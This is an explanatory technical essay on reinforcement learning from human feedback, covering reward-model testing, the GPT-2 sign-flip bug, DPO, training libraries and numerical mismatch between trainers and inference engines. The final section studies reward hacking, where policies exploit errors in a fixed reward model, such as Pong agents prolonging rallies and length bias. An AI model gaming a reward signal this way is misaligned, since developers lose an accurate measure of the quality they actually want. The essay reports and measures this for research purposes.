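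In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared batching, which none of this earlier work had tested, with the other two options. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, simulating the labeller with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their batched version collected 25,600 comparisons per round and retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points each time. Their online version updated both after every 64 comparisons.

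Batched and online training both beat offline training. The best method was a form of online training that collected comparisons of the responses whose relative quality was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues noted that batched training improves as the rounds get shorter, but that each round requires training new models, so the computation becomes a burden. Updating the existing models online avoids training new ones each round, but earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that multiplies each policy gradient.

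These results are good evidence that offline training wastes labels, but weaker evidence against batching, because simulated labels arrive instantly and contain no careless mistakes. The experiment therefore left out the delays and quality problems that had made Ziegler and colleagues give up online collection.

### Batches in later projects

OpenAI's next summarisation project used batches from the start. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) alternated between sending labellers large sets of comparisons and retraining their models on all the labels so far. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

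The improvement over 38% is smaller than it looks. Labellers in 2020 chose between two summaries instead of four, so random choices would have agreed 50% of the time. The closer supervision may also have mattered more than the batching, though the slower pace made supervision easier. Stiennon and colleagues say that they changed their data collection and training procedures as they went along, instead of exactly repeating the cycle in their diagram.

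Anthropic used a similar cycle for its early assistant, which it called "iterated online RLHF". According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 collected new comparisons in batches, typically every week, from people talking to the newest models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) argues that a better policy produces more high-quality responses to compare, so the next reward model can learn finer distinctions among them. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset.

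*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed through repeated rounds of labelling, reward model training and policy training. The team tested reward models of different ages on the same batches of comparisons. The reward model from September 2024 matched labellers' choices 72.5% of the time on the latest batch in its training data, but only 56–58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would score 50%.

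Adding each new batch to the training data brought the reward model's accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%, without reducing its accuracy on older ones. The drop in accuracy on new batches shows how quickly a frozen reward model can go out of date. The team's prompts also became outdated. When they trained two policies from the same checkpoint, the one trained on prompts from recent conversations raised their measure of engagement among active users by 10.6% relative to the one trained on older prompts.

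### Testing the reward stage

A reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer, so developers can test it on comparisons held out of its training data. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons from each reward predictor. They adjusted the regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its data, to keep the loss on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

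Overall accuracy can hide specific faults, so Stiennon and colleagues also built narrower tests. In one, labellers made small edits that improved a summary, and the reward model had to pick the edited version. In another, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary.

| Test | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labellers on news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
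| Prefers a summary improved by small edits | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers an improved summary that is also shorter | | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Rejects a summary with the roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% | |

The reward model's accuracy of 66.5% was close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another, so there was little room for improvement. The test with shorter summaries revealed a bias towards length that the overall results would not have shown. Training a policy against this reward model would encourage summaries longer than people want.

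None of these tests requires training a policy, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers also studied the reward model's design separately and found that doubling its training data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling its size added about 1.8.

Noisy labels in a held-out test set can hide the improvement from training a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of responses in one dataset. On a test set that used one randomly chosen judgement per pair, an untrained reward model scored 59.0% and trained ones scored between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, the untrained model scored 66.8% and the trained ones about 71%. Training on the noisier labels worked almost as well as training on the agreed ones, so the extra judgements were mainly useful for testing.

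Developers can also look at which responses get high scores. One simple way is best-of-N sampling, which draws many responses from an existing model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This puts some optimization pressure on the reward model without reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare reward models with ROUGE and found that selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries much sooner.

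Reading samples doesn't scale well, so Nie and colleagues automated part of it. They measured features such as length, emoji count and phrases like "I feel like", then compared them between preferred and rejected responses, and between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. If a feature is much more common in the preferred or high-scoring responses, a policy may learn to produce it whether or not it makes the response better.

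### Testing the policy stage

If a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, the reward or the algorithm could be at fault. Developers can rule out the learned reward by training on a known one instead. The 2017 comparison of training on the true reward, on synthetic labels and on human labels allows this kind of diagnosis. A failure on the true reward would point to the reinforcement learning algorithm or its settings. If training failed with both kinds of labels but not with the true reward, the likely cause would be the learned reward. If it failed only with human labels, the likely cause would be the labels themselves.

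Language tasks have no built-in score, so Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its estimate of whether a text was positive as the true reward. They could train a policy on this mock reward directly with PPO, or use the classifier as a simulated labeller that always picked the most positive of four continuations. Training on a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training on the classifier's score directly. This was good evidence that both stages worked before any human labels were involved.

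Passing a mock test doesn't guarantee good results with people. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time. Training against the classifier showed that PPO could raise a reward, but the classifier was a poor substitute for human judgements of happy writing.

Later research uses stronger models in place of human labellers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) labels data with a "gold" reward model that is significantly larger than the reward models trained on its choices. The researchers can check a policy against the gold model at any point to see whether it is improving by the standard that produced the labels.

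A known reward also lets developers measure how far PPO falls short of the best possible result, whereas an increase in reward shows only that PPO is working to some extent. The formula for the optimal policy gives the highest reward available at each KL divergence from the reference model. Developers need to compare policies at the same divergence because a policy can get extra reward simply by drifting further. No test with human labels could have revealed PPO's shortfall on the sentiment task, since nobody knows the true reward behind people's choices.

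Replaying recorded data helps check new code. Two training runs produce different responses once their policies differ even slightly, so small bugs are hard to distinguish from bad luck. If the old and new code receive the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards, any differences in the resulting policies must come from the update code. This is how Hugging Face traced the problem with the Adam optimiser.

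These tests suggest where to look first when training goes wrong.

| Symptom | Likely source | Isolating test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score doesn't rise | Policy stage | Train on a known reward |
| The first updates change the policy far more than expected | Policy stage | Replay recorded prompts, responses and rewards |
| The score rises but people see no improvement | Reward stage | Label some of the highest-scoring samples |
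| Labellers approve of the outputs but researchers don't | Human labels | Have researchers answer the same comparisons |
| The text is fluent but keeps getting worse | Connection between the stages | Score a good and a bad response, then check the numbers that reach PPO |

The table is only a first guess at the cause. A rising score with no real improvement can also come from over-optimisation, which appears only when the stages are joined.

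### The sign-flip bug

One of the 2019 team's bugs was in the connection between the stages. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward on the task of writing positive continuations. PPO should have been maximising the reward model's score, r, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, ρ. Reversing both terms would have produced gibberish, because the policy would have earned more by moving away from normal text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which cancelled the reversal for that term alone. PPO was in effect maximising

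−r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Training therefore pushed the policy toward the lowest-scoring text that still sounded natural. The labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the reward model gave such text very low scores. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

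OpenAI has not published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a video by Jai and a LessWrong user called Writer, offers a plausible explanation. A single missing minus sign could have affected both the KL term and the total reward. The sign of the KL term would then have flipped twice and ended up correct, while the sign of the reward model's score would have flipped only once.

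The earlier example of two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, shows why the bug was hard to spot from the usual training statistics. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time and averages a score of 0.93. With the bug, it gives the better response 27% of the time and averages 0.47. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.11, and the quantity PPO maximises goes up during training. The problem would be visible only in the reward model's original score, before the sign change, which would fall below its starting average of 0.7.

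Testing the reward model alone would not have caught the bug if, as seems likely, the sign changed after the reward model computed its score. A mock reward would have caught it quickly, because the sentiment classifier's score would have gone down instead of up. But the test would have had to use the same code as the real run to combine the reward with the KL penalty. Otherwise, it could have passed despite the bug.

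Replay would have suited this bug particularly well. Reorganising code shouldn't change its results, so the old and new versions should compute the same final reward for the same recorded response. But the replay would have to start from the reward model's raw score, because a test that gave recorded final rewards straight to PPO would skip the faulty step. Separate tests of each stage can therefore miss a bug in the code that joins the stages, so developers need at least one test that runs that code.

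Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop the training, like the Andon cord that lets workers at Toyota halt a production line. This only works if labellers see the model's outputs during training. With a frozen reward model and batched labels, they might not see any until the run is over, so developers who separate the stages need another way to monitor outputs.

### Diagnosing faults in deployed models

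Version 12 of Meta's chatbot model shows that a reward model can mislead developers after passing its usual tests. Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored the new model's responses higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. After its release, the share of users who engaged with it barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

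The team blamed over-optimisation. They now watch both win rates, treat a large gap between them as a warning, and try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement improved again. The exact threshold is based on one clear failure and a few successes in a single product, so other developers would need to find their own, but they could more easily copy the practice of checking a second set of prompts.

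Some reward faults don't show up in any routine measurement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but no benchmark score collapsed and no training statistic jumped. The first clue came from usage data, which showed that responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

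To find the cause, the researchers took responses from reinforcement learning and checked whether each reward signal had scored those that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style favored responses with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The researchers could identify the faulty reward from existing outputs, without training another policy.

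Fixing the model took more work because the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and some responses containing creatures had ended up in the supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it still mentioned goblins, so the company added an instruction to suppress them.

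## Swapping components, and the software libraries that support it

The policy stage needs only a score for each response, so developers can replace either the source of the scores or the learning algorithm without changing the other. They have done both many times since 2022. Some libraries let users change the reward by passing in a different function. But most libraries generate responses with one program and train on them with another, and small numerical differences between the two programs can ruin a training run.

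### One reward model for several policies

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This saved a lot of computation. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could also be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for PPO's value network. The choice of reward model therefore depended partly on the policy-training algorithm. RLOO and GRPO have no value network, so they wouldn't have needed a reward model suitable for initializing one.

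Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, used one reward model with 6 to 7 billion parameters to train summarisation policies with 440 million to 20 billion parameters. For the 6-billion and 20-billion policies, people preferred the PPO-trained policy's summaries to those of the model it started from more than 70% of the time. A reward model can therefore be used to train a policy about three times its size, though we can't tell from this experiment whether a larger reward model would have done better.

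OpenAI also changed parts of each stage independently. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time instead of comparing two, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt and required no changes to PPO. PPO made the models worse at some public language benchmarks, and the team largely fixed this, without changing the reward model, by mixing in updates on the kind of text used for pretraining.

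### AI labellers, verifiers and judges

Developers can replace the human labellers without changing the later steps. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares responses using written principles. AI labels are much cheaper, but Pan and colleagues warn that AI labellers tend to favour their own outputs and can be affected by the order of the options. A reward model trained on such comparisons can learn these biases, and the policy stage can't correct them.

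For problems with checkable answers, a verifier can also replace the reward model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 this way with PPO, and DeepSeek did the same for R1 with GRPO. For tasks that no program can check, such as giving advice, another language model can grade each response during training, often against a written rubric, but this brings back the biases of AI labellers.

Some reward models score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The policy gradient can handle this, since it allows a reward after any token, but the scoring can be slow. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, warns that running a 7-billion-parameter step-by-step reward model over 32,000-token responses could take a significant amount of time compared with generating them. A developer who makes this swap may therefore have to reorganise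 the system so that scoring runs alongside training, even though the policy-gradient formula stays the same.

### Doing without reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling, which OpenAI's summarisation team used to compare reward models, can also replace the policy stage. The original model generates N responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, one better than the other, a user with N = 4 gets the worse response only if all four samples are the worse one, so they get the better response 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94% of the time.

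This requires no policy training, but every answer costs N times as much to generate. It also can't move far from the original model. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the original model's is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 1.8 for N = 16. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks had a target divergence of 6 in the Hugging Face reproduction, and reaching that would take about 1,100 samples for every answer. A policy trained with PPO can get there with one.

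Havrilla and colleagues removed both the reward model and the rollouts. They labelled preferred summaries +1 and rejected ones −1, then trained on this fixed dataset with implicit language Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm did slightly worse than PPO but used a fraction of the compute. It also did better with these simple labels than with scores from the learned reward model, so it did not need the reward stage.

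### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for π*, the optimal policy under the KL penalty with reference model ρ. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its own optimal policy. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Write y₊ for the response people preferred and y₋ for the one they rejected, and put the network being trained, π, in place of π*. The difference in scores is then

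m = β log(π(y₊ | x) / ρ(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / ρ(y₋ | x))

and the loss is the usual one for a reward model:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ))

DPO trains the policy as if it were a reward model whose score for a response is β times the log-ratio. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in the direction

β (1 − P) [∇log π(y₊ | x) − ∇log π(y₋ | x)]

where P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the predicted probability of the choice that people actually made. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the prediction was wrong.

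In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, π equals ρ before training, so m is 0 and the prediction is 50%. If 73% of people prefer the better response, the loss is lowest when the prediction reaches 73%, which requires m = 1. The resulting policy is the one RLHF would reach with the same β if PPO found the exact optimum.

DPO needs only two networks, the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't generate any text during training. But developers lose several things that the separate reward model provided:

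- **Unlabelled prompts.** InstructGPT's PPO stage needed no human labels, because the reward model could score whatever the policy wrote. DPO learns only from responses that someone has already compared. Pan and colleagues note that these fixed pairs don't adapt as the model's behaviour changes.
- **Interchangeable rewards.** A verifier's score can't go straight into the DPO loss. Developers first have to turn the scores into pairs of better and worse responses.
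- **Reuse and testing.** There is no standalone reward model to train a second policy against, or to test and repair before policy training begins.

DPO is good evidence against the idea that modularity makes learning from preferences simple, because removing the boundary between the stages produced a simpler method. However, DPO relies on a simple formula for the optimal policy, which exists because each episode is one prompt and one response, with no unpredictable events in between. That also supports the rival explanation that RLHF was easy to build because training language models is an unusually easy reinforcement learning problem.

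### A reward as a plain function

Hugging Face's library TRL shows how little the policy stage needs to know about the reward. This is a simplified version of a test from Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026):

```python
def prefer_short(completion_ids, **kwargs):
    return [-len(response) for response in completion_ids]

trainer = GRPOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B",
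    reward_funcs=prefer_short,
    train_dataset=prompts,
)
trainer.train()
```

The function takes a list of responses and returns a number for each, in this case the negative of its length in tokens, so the model should learn to stop immediately. To train on mathematics instead, a user could pass in a suitable dataset and the ready-made `accuracy_reward` function, used in the example in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, without changing the training algorithm.

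One training step in TRL has seven phases. Suppose the library samples four responses to a prompt.

1. It draws a batch of prompts.
2. The model writes the responses, which turn out to be 80, 100, 100 and 120 tokens long.
3. The reward function scores them −80, −100, −100 and −120.
4. The trainer subtracts the average, −100, to get advantages of 20, 0, 0 and −20. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.
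5. The trainer computes the probability of every token in the responses, and from these the clipped loss and its gradient.
6. The optimiser changes the weights.
7. The trainer copies the new weights to the program that generates text, if that is a separate one.

The user's function appears only in phase 3. The other phases are identical for a learned reward model, a verifier or a judge.

### What the libraries share

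Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of the library's first stable release, compares it with several others, including OpenRLHF and verl. ByteDance develops verl, which the 2025 paper *HybridFlow* introduced. AReaL, from Ant Group and its research arm inclusionAI, was built to generate and train at the same time. In early 2026, all four relied on general-purpose software for most of the heavy work:

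| Library | Generates text with | Trains with | Coordinates the parts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | its own code or vLLM | DeepSpeed or FSDP | ordinary Python |
| OpenRLHF | vLLM | DeepSpeed | Ray |
| verl | vLLM or SGLang | FSDP or Megatron | Ray |
| AReaL | vLLM or SGLang | FSDP, Megatron or Archon | ordinary Python, optionally Ray |

vLLM and SGLang are inference engines, programs designed to generate text from language models quickly. DeepSpeed, FSDP and Megatron split training across many GPUs, and Ray runs the parts of a program on different machines. The division of labour lets each library reuse these tools as well as the learning algorithm. It also lets developers choose a library by scale. TRL can run on a single GPU, while developers have tested verl on models with 671 billion parameters.

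TRL's developers are more sceptical about modularity. The library supports more than 75 training methods. Hugging Face observes that reward models looked essential for PPO, became optional with DPO and then returned as verifiers, which need not be models. Software built around the original idea of a reward model would have become obsolete twice. The developers therefore share as little code as possible between methods, and their separate implementations of RLOO and GRPO are almost identical line by line. An earlier common interface for all the ways of judging outputs went mostly unused.

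The interface that has lasted is therefore minimal, taking in responses and returning numbers. Even PPO has become less central. The announcement lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO as TRL's stable methods, but not PPO.

### Generating and training at the same time

In a simple training loop, the training GPUs sit idle while the model generates responses. Hugging Face estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3 minutes to generate a batch of 512 responses, each 2,000 tokens long, on one H100 GPU. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 32,000-token responses, the estimate is 3.7 hours. In GRPO, the other responses in a group also have to wait for the slowest one, because the advantages depend on the group's average reward.

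Most of the surveyed libraries deal with this by running generation and training on separate GPUs, with a buffer of finished responses in between. The inference engine keeps generating responses while the trainer works on earlier ones. This uses the hardware more fully, but the trainer updates the policy using responses from a slightly older version of it.

AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead of training. When new weights are ready, it starts no new responses, finishes those in progress and then updates the engine. It can also reweight old samples by the ratio of the new and old policies' probabilities, capped at 5. Other libraries discard responses that are too old. PipelineRL, from ServiceNow, swaps the weights between tokens, so a single response may come from several versions of the policy.

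Changing the reward is still easy in these systems. Hugging Face notes that AReaL and several others can also train a model to imitate a stronger teacher model, because the teacher's probabilities can replace the verifier in the scoring phase.

### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

The inference engine and the trainer can produce different results even with exactly the same weights, because they are separate programs that do their calculations in different orders and computers round the result of each calculation. For example, BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training language models, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078.

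Such differences build up over billions of operations, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also make the programs choose different experts, which makes the probabilities differ much more. As a result, training that is nominally on-policy (using the current policy's own responses) is slightly off-policy.

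In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with scores of 11 and 10, the true gradient is 0.25. Suppose the trainer computes probabilities of exactly one half, but the engine picks the better response 51% of the time. Without a baseline, this mismatch of one percentage point raises the average gradient estimate to 0.51 × 5.5 − 0.49 × 5 = 0.355, which is 42% too high. With a baseline of 10.5, every sample still gives 0.25.

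Subtracting a group average doesn't solve the problem for long responses, however. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write p for the trainer's probabilities, q for the engine's, s for ∇log p and a for the expected advantage after a token. At any point in a response, the average update is

E_q[a s] = E_q[a] E_q[s] + Cov_q(a, s)

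If the trainer and the engine agreed, E_q[s] would be zero and the first term, called the drift, would vanish. When they disagree, the drift vanishes only if the average advantage is zero. A group baseline makes the average advantage zero for the prompt as a whole, but partway through a response it is positive after a correct first step and negative after a mistake. The drift therefore pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's in promising partial answers and pushes them away in unpromising ones.

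### How much damage the mismatch does

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two inference engines, vLLM and VeXact, in otherwise identical runs. The researchers built VeXact so that its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They used REINFORCE, with one update per batch, to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems. With vLLM, the reward improved until about step 280 and then fell from 0.57 to 0.26. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.75. Final scores on the 2024 AIME competition were 0.07 with vLLM and 0.53 with VeXact.

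GRPO needs the old policy's probabilities for its ratio. The trainer can recompute them or use the ones the inference engine recorded. Both methods failed with vLLM in experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The training reward fell to about 0.4 with recorded probabilities and eventually collapsed to almost zero with recomputed ones. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

Recomputing also hid the problem from any team watching only the estimated KL divergence. The ratio then compared the trainer with itself, so the estimate stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

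Clipping can also cause trouble when the ratio is computed from recorded probabilities. Hugging Face's developers expected the short-response test above to succeed within a handful of steps, but the model failed to learn. The trainer used 32-bit numbers while vLLM used BF16. For some tokens, this difference alone pushed the ratio outside the clipping range, so the algorithm ignored them as if the policy had already moved too far. Hugging Face calls this "phantom clipping". A gap of 0.18 between two log-probabilities is enough to reach the usual limit of 1.2, and the gaps had a standard deviation of up to 0.24.

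The developers then removed the precision gap from the ratio but still computed the gradient in 32 bits, and the model learned. This is strong evidence that the ratio had caused the failure. Running the trainer's calculations in BF16 also worked, as did running vLLM in 32 bits or raising the learning rate tenfold. But a run that matched the two programs and also stored the weights in BF16 failed at the low learning rate, probably because most updates were too small to change the stored numbers.

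### More precise numbers

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed switching both programs to FP16, an older 16-bit format that covers a smaller range of numbers than BF16 but is eight times as precise. In the paper's measurements, the switch made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

One test of the training algorithms used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time before training. A model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in another, then collapsed. A correction that reweighted individual tokens raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent the collapse. Only a correction based on whole responses kept BF16 training stable, but the model learned slowly and reached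 95%. Training with FP16 reached 99%.

FP16 also nearly eliminated the differences between the algorithms. Some published comparisons of GRPO and its successors may therefore partly measure how well each algorithm tolerates rounding errors. Qi and colleagues caution that very large models could exceed FP16's range. Developers who generate text with 8-bit numbers to save money will still have a mismatch.

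### Reweighting the tokens

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's. This is the same idea as PPO's ratio and has the same weakness, since a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the update. Developers therefore cap the ratio, typically at a fixed value such as 2, or drop those tokens.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed cap affects the wrong tokens. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the engine gives it 0.5. This is a serious disagreement, but the ratio is 1.98 and stays under the cap. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.009, the ratio is 2.2 and the cap applies, even though rounding errors could easily explain the difference. Yu and colleagues use a cap that depends on the trainer's probability:

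weight = min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p))

With λ = 1, the first token's weight falls from 1.98 to 1.01, while the second token's weight falls only from 2.2 to 1.98. For each of three mixture-of-experts models, the method had a higher average score on five mathematics benchmarks than the other corrections tested.

Reweighting alone may not be enough when the engine also has old weights. Li and colleagues compared corrections under each source of error, training a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. Besides reweighting, they tested score centring, which removes the drift by subtracting the engine's average s at each token. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Ordinary on-policy training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

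| Correction | Engine uses 8-bit numbers | Engine keeps the initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Reweighting | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centring completely repaired the damage from 8-bit numbers but did badly with outdated weights. Li and colleagues explain that the numerical error stays about the same size during training, whereas the error from outdated weights grows, because a biased update moves the trainer further from the engine, which biases the next update more. Their own method treats the two errors separately and updates the engine early when the reweighting becomes unreliable. With outdated weights, the method stayed slightly closer to on-policy training than the combination in the last row, but its accuracy was about the same, at 31.7%.

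The claim that the numerical error stays constant may hold only for short, stable runs. In their longer runs, Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse.

### Making the engines agree

Developers can also remove specific causes of disagreement between the inference engine and the trainer. For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek recorded which experts the engine used and made the trainer use the same ones. It also recorded which unlikely tokens the engine had excluded from sampling, so that the trainer could exclude them too. Inference engines normally return only the tokens, their probabilities and the reason the response ended, so these fixes require an interface that passes more information to the trainer.

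The most thorough remedy is to make the calculations identical. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every operation that computes the probabilities in vLLM and in TorchTitan, a training library. They then used vLLM's operations in both and wrote new code to compute the gradients. Identical results generally require a fixed order of calculation, which can be slower. The two programs also become less interchangeable, because changing an operation in one now requires the same change in the other.

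The benefits can be large. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), which describes a similar system for the SkyRL library, cites two runs in which the company Fireworks trained the model GLM-5.2. In the run with a mismatch, clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. In the run with identical calculations, clipping discarded no tokens and training remained stable.

The mismatch arises within the policy stage, because one program generates responses and another learns from them. Separating the reward stage from the policy stage doesn't cause it, and a system that learned the goal and the behaviour together would have the same problem if it used a separate inference engine. The mismatch does show a drawback of reusing general-purpose software, because vLLM's developers originally designed it to serve text to users, for whom a small error in a token's probability hardly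 matters.

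## What separation costs: policies that exploit a fixed reward model

Freezing the reward model lets developers test it before they train a policy, but it also locks in any mistakes the tests missed. Policy training then makes responses more likely if they score higher than they deserve. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the responses' true quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is probably the main objection to RLHF's two-stage design, although separating the stages may not cause it.

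### How a policy finds the errors

A reward model is usually most accurate on responses like those in its training data, and policy training moves the policy's responses away from that data. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length, so the training data includes almost none of them. The further the policy's responses move from the data, the more the reward model has to extrapolate.

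*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length bias as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Random errors alone would do less damage. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean 0. The expected quality of a response with score s is then

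E[quality | s] = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Expected quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast. Quality can fall as scores rise only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the training data.

Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in 2017 when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies repeating the same sequence of moves. The labels were synthetic, so careless labelling can't explain the result. The researchers attributed it to two things: the agent's behaviour had changed since the labelling, and the reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent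 loses most points, so the early clips probably showed very few points being won. They concluded that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL learning".

Developers can't detect over-optimisation just by holding out some prompts, as they would for ordinary overfitting. A policy that has learned to write long, confident answers will get high scores from the reward model on new prompts too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* therefore calls over-optimisation a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem.

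### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout many training runs would take too many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured how the gold score changed.

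Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is measured from the original policy's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation improves the gold score at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using only results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

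To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

The gold score at the peak is βd. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is 0.90.

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.00 | −0.42 |

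At a divergence of 148, the policy is no better than the initial policy. This would not show in the proxy's score, because in these experiments the score kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

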